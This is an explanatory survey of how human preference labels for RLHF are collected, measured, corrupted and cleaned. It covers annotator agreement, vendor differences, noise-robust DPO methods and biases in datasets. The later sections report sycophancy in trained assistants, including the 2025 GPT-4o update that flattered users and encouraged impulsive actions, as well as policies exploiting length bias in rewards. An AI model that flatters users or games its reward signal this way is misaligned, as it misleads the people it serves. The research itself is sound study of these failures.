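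Wen and colleagues had five responses to compare for each prompt. They split them into five tasks, each with three neighbouring responses, and gave the tasks to different annotators. If the responses are arranged in a circle, the five tasks cover all ten possible pairs, and half of the pairs appear twice.

Comparisons from different people can form a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The team's algorithm draws an arrow from each winner to its loser and merges the responses in any loop into a tie. It repeats this until no loops remain, then ranks the responses by following the arrows. If A, B and C all beat D, they end up tied above D.

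Merging avoids imposing an order where the judgments conflict, but one mistake can erase several correct judgments. If annotators correctly rank A above B, B above C and C above D, and someone then marks D above A by mistake, all four responses end up tied. The Cheems benchmark's 2,492 prompts give nearly 25,000 possible pairs of responses, of which about 17,600 have a winner. Most or all of the rest are ties, including those that annotators marked themselves.

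Cheems relied on several rounds of checking to prevent such mistakes. Two annotators worked on each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They settled differences by discussing the guidelines, and passed cases they couldn't resolve to more senior staff. One team then rechecked 30% of the labels, a second team independently rechecked another 30%, and researchers validated the result. The reviewers' work also included hidden items with known answers. Discussion, unlike HelpSteer3's arithmetic, can catch misread instructions. But it may also persuade an annotator with a reasonable minority view to give way, and the final label won't show this.

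### Two vendors and their reward models

Scale AI supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3's general, science and code samples, and Translated supplied those for samples in other languages. Both groups used the same six-point scale, but the final labels from Scale AI's annotators clustered around −2 and +2, while those from Translated's clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments.

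Their other explanation is that the multilingual prompts were easier, so good and bad models would differ less on them. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023. But the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels still formed two peaks. This suggests that the prompts' age isn't the whole explanation, although early users may have asked simpler questions in other languages than they did about code. A developer could separate the two causes by sending the same few hundred pairs to both vendors.

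The team trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on different parts of the data and measured how often each picked the better response.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Wang and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points over the best earlier reward models, which had scored 70.1 on RM-Bench and 64.3 on JudgeBench. The new annotations explain only part of that gain, because training the same starting model on the older HelpSteer2 data produced scores of 77.3 and 68.6. The best HelpSteer3 subset scored 5.1 points higher than HelpSteer2 on each test.

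Combining both vendors' labels gave worse results than using either vendor's alone. A reward model outputs a single score, so it may not be able to fit two groups that weigh things differently. The model trained on Scale AI's labels was much more sensitive to length. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the wrong answer in an RM-Bench pair became longer, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Reward models that write a critique before giving a score did better on the combined data, reaching 82.7 and 75.1, but they started from a different model and need more than 100 times as much computation per judgment.

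The team then used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with reinforcement learning. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on Scale AI's labels and to 80.7 with an older reward model. It rose to only 69.8 with the multilingual reward model, even though that one had the highest RM-Bench score. A language model grades Arena Hard, and it may share some of the first reward model's bias toward longer answers.

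### Pay and working conditions

Wang and colleagues describe their annotators' conditions mostly by reporting the vendors' own policies. Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living, and shows the rate on its platform. It offers support around the clock, staff who review pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous complaints. Translated promises active annotators at least their local minimum wage. It also limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs to reduce the unpaid time they spend looking for work. Annotators can appeal against bad reviews and disciplinary decisions.

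Neither vendor's description includes an hourly figure, and a policy is weaker evidence than payment records. A minimum wage for active annotators is also hard to interpret without knowing which hours count. Annotators may spend a long time on guidelines, qualification tests and tasks that they end up flagging, and their real hourly pay depends on whether the vendor pays for that time. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour, but this was for recruited experts on a small test set, so it is little evidence of what ordinary annotators earn. Wen and colleagues report their annotators' hours and output but not their wages.

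These details affect the labels as well as the annotators. Annotators paid per comparison lose money when they stop to check a fact, unlike those paid by the hour. NVIDIA's guidelines encouraged annotators to look up claims with a search engine and forbade them to use language models, and both rules are easier to follow when the pay covers the extra time. A buyer can ask the vendor how it pays annotators and compare the answer with the time they spend on each task.

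Annotators' working conditions also depend on what they have to read. NVIDIA removed harmful content, profanity and personal information before annotation, which reduced the risk to its annotators. As a result, though, a model cannot learn much from HelpSteer3-Preference about responding to dangerous requests. A developer who needs comparisons of responses to such requests has to ask people to read harmful material, and should budget for warnings, breaks and the right to skip a task without losing pay.

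## Disagreement between annotators and errors in the labels

Two annotators who follow the same guidelines will still choose different responses in some pairs. One may have misread a response. Both may have read carefully but want different things from an answer. Or neither may have had a preference, but the task required them to pick one. The labels look the same in all three cases, but the sensible remedy differs.

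### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It includes agreement by luck, since two people who flip coins will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random but kept their overall share of each label. If both choose the first response half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, so raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

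When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be low even if the annotators almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations made controlled comparisons. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance, given how often each accepted, was also 99.5%. Preference labels rarely have this problem if the software randomises which response appears first. The labels then split about evenly between first and second, and kappa is about $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement.

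Researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when there are more than two annotators, missing judgments or graded scales. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports it for five-point ratings of how similar two responses are. Alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. The annotators rated pairs quite consistently when they saw them again later with the responses swapped, so the lower figure is probably due to different ideas of what "similar in meaning" covers rather than to carelessness.

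An agreement figure also depends on whether it is calculated before or after outlying judgments are removed. A kappa computed after HelpSteer3-Preference's rule has dropped them overstates how well the annotators agreed. If five people flip coins to choose between −1 and +1, their kappa is about 0, but the kappa of the three judgments the rule keeps is 1.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

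$$p_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p_o - 1}}{2}.$$

If two equally accurate annotators make errors independently and agree on 73% of pairs, each is right with probability $p \approx 0.84$. The majority vote of three such annotators is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 93%.

The same 73% agreement can also arise if 46% of the pairs are so easy that every annotator gets them right, and every annotator guesses on the other 54%. Each annotator is then right only 73% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators is also right only 73% of the time, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

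Adding a third judgment to each pair does not help distinguish these cases. With only two possible labels, how often two annotators agree determines how often three will be unanimous, which is 59.5% of the time in both cases. With four judgments, the annotators would split two against two on 11% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 20% if they were guessing on the hard pairs. Collecting four judgments on each of a few hundred pairs can therefore show whether extra judgments are worth buying for the rest.

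Annotators can also make the same mistake. If they all believe a confident but false answer, the label is wrong even though the agreement rate goes up. A shared preference for length or flattery raises agreement in the same way.

### Showing a pair to the same person twice

Many buyers check annotators by having an expert relabel some of their work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works poorly for preferences. In their model, an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and guesses the rest. The annotator then agrees with the expert with probability

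$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \mathbb{E}\big[4\,(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)\big],$$

where $p$ is now the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.95, a fully careful annotator matches the expert 90.5% of the time. If both are 0.6, the careful annotator matches 52% of the time and a pure guesser 50%, so the check says almost nothing about effort. On three of the four datasets that the team examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. A company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

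The team instead puts some pairs in an annotator's queue twice. The two answers match with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ measures how often a careful person effectively answers at random on the second viewing. This method needs no expert, and it doesn't penalise a careful annotator with unusual tastes.

It needs $\delta$ to be small, which Liu and colleagues expect of a careful annotator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Ten people compared responses that made different use of what a chatbot remembered about them, then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. When the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance, compared with 34 of 46 cases for the other comparisons. If all ten people had been fully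 careful, the overall figure would put $\delta$ at 0.64. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a careful person can appear to be guessing when the responses are close. Repeated pairs should therefore have a fairly clear winner, and the software should swap the order of the responses to catch people who always click on the left.

Liu and colleagues also studied how to pay annotators for measured quality. The company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ checked labels if the bonus is proportional to the measured score, but only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ if the bonus is pass-or-fail. Either bonus would fully reward an annotator who always picks the longer response, because those answers are perfectly consistent.

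### Answers without a settled opinion

People often answer survey questions on which they have no view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse documented that many respondents gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and calls such answers non-attitudes. It distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference can still be useful. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference, and training on it is defensible.

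Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a preference is settled: repeating the item later, rewording it, changing the order, and asking about related items. They applied the first two to existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for cases in which the same person had scored very similar material and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

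Forty-four of the inconsistent PRISM cases involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could consider balanced or evasive. The team classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task errors and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common each type is among all ratings. The team also found that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this is partly circular because they used the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

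PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

When the team removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The most important result is that annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the others did. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but its results section gives it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

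An annotator removed for inconsistency isn't necessarily a worse judge. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so part of the link between consistency and severity may arise because ratings near the ends of the scale have less room to vary. Filtering would then favour people who give extreme ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering on these tests improves a reward model. Their evidence comes from scores on a scale, and the rates of inconsistency may be lower for preference pairs. A person whose score for "Hi there!" varies from 10 to 100 might still choose consistently between two greetings shown side by side.

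The team says inattention can explain only some of this, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little about who was inconsistent, so a developer cannot solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Differences between people

Annotators may interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean supportive. Repeated items do not reveal this difference, because each annotator can apply their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the instructions, so the remedy is to clarify them. If annotators understand the question in the same way and still disagree, they may value different things.

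There is good evidence that such differences are related to people's backgrounds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic, and by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. A team that recruits annotators from a narrow population may therefore get high agreement and mistake it for accuracy.

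Taking a majority vote among annotators reduces random errors, but it also hides minority preferences, because it discards outvoted judgments whether they reflect mistakes or different values. If 80% of annotators prefer a blunt answer and 20% prefer a gentle one, then with one judgment per pair, 20% of the labels favor the gentle answer. Taking the majority of three judgments lowers this to 10%, and the majority of five lowers it to 6%.

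Annotators' circumstances may matter as well as their backgrounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress or distressing material could change what people reward. Let $p_s$ be the probability that an annotator in state $s$ prefers one response. The labels then reflect the average over all the states that occurred during the work:

$$\bar{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

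Suppose rested annotators prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 65% of the time and exhausted annotators do so 40% of the time. If one annotator in five is exhausted, the careful answer wins 60% of comparisons. If four in five are exhausted, it wins 45%, and collecting more labels from the same workforce will only make the reversed preference look more certain. Shared conditions also make judgments less independent. If the judgments of $n$ annotators have a correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judgments, so five judgments with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

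This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the paper does not measure such a change in preference data. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, but vendors may move the same people between moderation and preference work. A developer can look for an effect with little extra labeling by repeating some pairs at the beginning and end of a shift.

### What wrong labels do to training

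Researchers study label errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of pairs. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, a response that should win with probability $p$ wins with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$ in the data. The better response still wins more often as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, but the difference between the two responses' win rates is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Detecting a weak pattern in the labels then takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs.

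| Labels flipped | Recorded win rate of a response that should win 90% | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 |

Label errors also cause a problem for DPO because its updates give the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. If the policy separates good responses from bad ones by a margin of 2.2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.9. When 10% of the labels are flipped, the correct and flipped pairs contribute equally to the update, in opposite directions. Beyond this point, the policy can reduce the loss only by memorising individual pairs, including the flipped ones.

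*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a reward model to compare policies trained on flipped labels with one trained the same way on the original labels. A score of 50 would mean that the flips did no harm. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of labels flipped, a modest loss, but the damage was severe at 30%, where it scored 34.5. *CompassDPO* (2026) also reports that DPO was highly sensitive to flips on safety data, and that every method tested got worse as the flips increased.

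Real mistakes are less evenly spread across pairs. People mostly err on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response does little harm, but the model can learn their errors if they follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair. Accuracy fell sharply for all the existing methods, and most for DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model.

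For reward models, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labeled single responses as good or bad, flipped 20% of the labels, and then trained a small network on the frozen output of an existing reward model. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the correct labels that the predictions explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
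|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| SelectiveRM, the team's method | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM leaves out responses whose labels conflict with those of similar responses. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on clean labels, so it can't show how much of the shortfall came from the flipped labels. The improvement shrank after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 74.5% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts when trained with SelectiveRM and to 72.7% when trained with the ordinary reward model.

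### Where published noise rates come from

Papers on label noise often quote an error rate for HH-RLHF, and the figures vary widely. Pan and colleagues estimate that 39% of its labels are noisy, compared with 3.6% for HelpSteer and 6.1% for UltraFeedback. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. That total is exactly twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF, so Cleanlab evidently assessed each response separately.

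That makes little sense for comparative labels, because a chosen response is only the better of two. The text of the vinegar answer alone doesn't show whether "chosen" or "rejected" is the right label, so the method could flag many labels even in a dataset with no mistakes. The team's labels for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback came from ratings of individual responses, which suit the method much better. The gap between 39% and 4% therefore reflects the type of label at least as much as how careful the annotators were.

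*RLTHF* (2025) treats 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of Reddit summaries as incorrect because a model preferred the response that the human annotator had rejected. The team reversed these labels, and DPO then improved on the SFT model by more than it did with the original labels. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. The reversals also made the labels more uniform and therefore easier to learn, which could help even if many of the human judgments had been reasonable.

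Neither figure comes from people rechecking the labels. To estimate a dataset's error rate, a developer can draw a few hundred pairs at random, have several careful annotators judge each one without seeing the original label, and look separately at the pairs on which they agree with one another but not with the dataset. Disagreement among the annotators on the other pairs reflects differences in people's preferences and should be counted separately from label errors.

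### Dealing with disputed labels

Buying more judgments per pair reduces independent errors but uses money that could buy more pairs. A single label that is right 84% of the time is worth 0.46 of a perfect one by the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, and a majority of three such labels is worth 0.74, which is 1.6 times the value for three times the price. If new pairs are cheap to generate, single labels on more pairs are usually a better use of the money for training. Repeated judgments are easier to justify for test sets, because an error there distorts every later comparison between models.

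Dropping disputed pairs, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, is simple, but it removes both close calls and questions on which people's values conflict. The remaining labels also make annotators seem to agree more than they did, and they contain no examples from which a reward model could learn to predict disagreement.

A developer can instead use the amount of disagreement as information about how strong the preference is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, train a reward model to give a wider reward gap to pairs with stronger preferences. For two pairs with reward gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, of which the first has the stronger preference, the loss is

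$$-\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

The second term is the ordinary reward-model loss, and the first is small only if $s_1$ is well above both $s_2$ and zero. The team tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. It also let the reward model match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, although each of those pairs required four judgments. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using the time they took to answer didn't help, perhaps because they were also writing justifications. The method discards ties, which could have served as examples of very weak preferences.

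Noise-tolerant losses require no extra judgments. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the labels swapped. Label-smoothed DPO, or cDPO, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so the policy gains nothing by becoming more certain than that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula for another correction, robust DPO or rDPO:

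$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the true flip rate, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. On any single pair, however, the subtracted term grows without limit as the margin widens, so a large model can keep lowering the loss by assigning higher probability to every label, including the flipped ones. Both corrections also use the same $\varepsilon$ whether one response is obviously better or the two are close.

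Newer methods try to identify individual bad labels. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) divide each pair's weight among three actions: training on the label as given, training on its reverse, and keeping the margin small as if the pair were a tie. The division depends on the policy's current margin on the pair, relative to its recent average. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on data with flipped labels and compared it with one trained by DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates on the 80 Vicuna prompts.

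| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr.DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO, which also filters pairs | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of more than five points, so small differences mean little. PLC-DPO's lead over rDPO is too large to be explained by sampling error. However, PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, with an average win rate of 60.7 across three models and seven tests. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy trained with reliability weighting beat DPO trained on clean labels, scoring 53.4 with 10% of its own labels flipped and slightly more, 55.1, with 30% flipped. Wrong labels can't themselves improve training, so part of these gains must come from something other than correcting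 the flipped labels. The methods may be correcting errors already in the original labels, or training less strongly on every pair.

These methods use the model's own predictions to decide which human labels to trust. With 5% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO put 26.5% of its total weight on reversing labels. Some of those reversals may have corrected errors already in the data, but others probably overrode correct labels that the model had not yet learned to predict. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the method ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable. An unusual but sincere preference is also easy to mistake for an error, so the method may discard the same minority views that a majority vote does.

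A developer can keep those views by giving the reward model one output per group, or one per annotator, instead of a single score for everybody. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Davani and colleagues, who found that models preserving individual annotators' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. But each output learns from fewer labels. If a group supplies 5% of a dataset of 40,000 pairs, its output has 2,000 to learn from, apart from whatever it can share with the others. Somebody also has to decide which group's scores to use when the assistant answers a user whose group is unknown. The approach needs annotator IDs, which many public datasets leave out. A developer could also spend a lot of money fitting a reward model to one person's guesses, so the dataset needs some repeated pairs.

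## Finding what the labels reward besides quality

Extra judgments cancel out random errors but strengthen errors that annotators share, and a high agreement rate doesn't reveal these shared errors. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator, judging independently, picks the longer one 60% of the time. The longer response then wins 60% of the labels with one judgment per pair, 65% with the majority of three, and 68% with the majority of five.

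To find such a bias, a developer has to work out what the winning responses have in common. They can guess at features such as length and measure them, or have a program propose the features.

### Describing a dataset automatically

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its method converts the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, then learns 32 recurring differences, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model writes a short description of each difference, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs that show it strongly. A second model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the team discards descriptions that don't match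 the difference they describe.

Comparing responses doesn't require labels, so a developer can check how they differ before paying annotators. In PRISM, whose responses came from 21 models, the differences were mostly in style, tone and refusal. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately different responses to each prompt, and these differed more in content and values.

Once labels exist, the team estimates each feature's effect with a logistic regression:

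$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more strongly the first response shows feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. With $\ell$ included, $\beta_j$ measures the feature's effect at equal length. The table gives some of the results as changes in win rate.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change, in points | How often it occurs |
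|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit replies | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

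The last row shows why someone still has to read the pairs. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left. A reward model could learn to mark sustainability down even when a user asks about it.

The features capture much, but not all, of what can be predicted, achieving about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. The team excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because embeddings are unlikely to reflect whether an answer is right.

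An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to derive written principles from preference pairs. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. It also identified the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena votes, which the earlier method missed.

### Length and formatting

A longer response often contains more useful information, so some preference for length is reasonable. It becomes a problem when annotators can't check every claim and take detail as a sign of knowledge. Guidelines don't necessarily prevent this, since Scale AI's labels for HelpSteer3 still produced a reward model that was highly sensitive to length.

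Reinforcement learning then passes the bias on, because the policy earns a higher reward by writing more. DPO can add a bias of its own. Its score for a response is a sum over tokens:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_j \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the sum over the response rises by 4 for a 400-token response and by 1 for a 100-token response. When the chosen response is the longer one, small increases in each token's log-probability are therefore enough to widen its margin over the rejected response.

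Formatting has large effects even at equal length. Besides the 19-point effect in Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate in Community Alignment by 48 points. But annotators differed more on this feature than on any other, and the team estimates that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. The preference for lists is therefore partly taste, and a developer could let users choose. The risk is that the model applies the format everywhere, as Llama did with bold headings in the delta learning experiment.

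### Confident tone and opening words

An annotator who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell justified doubt from evasion, and either may seem less helpful than a confident reply. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Some of that penalty is deserved, because the feature includes dodging the question as well as honest doubt. But a model trained on the labels can't be relied on to separate the two. Movva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by a different Zhou and colleagues, which found that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence.

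The preference isn't universal. PRISM encouraged annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and in its data definitive opinions lost 8 points and refusing to take any position lost 14. Mixing PRISM with HH-RLHF would give a reward model conflicting evidence about confidence unless the model learned to distinguish the subjects.

The beginning of a response can also have a disproportionate influence on the preference, an effect Lambert calls prefix bias. A hurried reader may form a view from the first sentence and skim the rest. Lambert does not estimate how strong the effect is in human labels.

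There is better evidence that openings can affect the trained model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a scoring method to select 25,000 pairs associated with yielding to social pressure from the Tülu 2.5 preference data. They cut every response to its first 20 tokens before training. The resulting model gave in to users more often than one trained on random pairs. A developer could test how much annotators relied on openings by cutting both responses in a pair after 20 words and asking new annotators to guess which one the original annotators preferred.

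### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by flattering them, endorsing their mistakes or abandoning a correct answer under pressure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. Those models are long out of date, but the paper's analysis of the training labels is still useful.

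"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, each feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, and truthfulness also helped.

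Training on such labels does not necessarily increase every kind of sycophancy. As Sharma and colleagues optimised responses more strongly against Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to its prompt. Using this version to choose the best of several responses produced more truthful answers than using the original.

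Agreeing with a user is often correct, which is a weakness of the 2023 analysis. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human ones in about 92% of test cases. The table compares chosen responses with the alternatives.

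| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that annotators like flattery. But ties, the pairs in which neither response agreed more, make the preference look weaker than it is. When one response agreed more, it won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A preference of that size can matter when a model is trained to maximize reward.

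The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is also hard to see as reassuring, because validating such claims is particularly harmful. Each category needed only 100 examples to appear in the breakdown, so a single gap could be off by several points, but a gap of 23.4 points is too large to dismiss as noise. Visitors to the site judged answers to their own prompts, which may explain why they liked being told they were right.

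### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

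The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that such ratings are often useful but sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that they probably amplified the problem. Fresher training data and changes to memory may also have contributed. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

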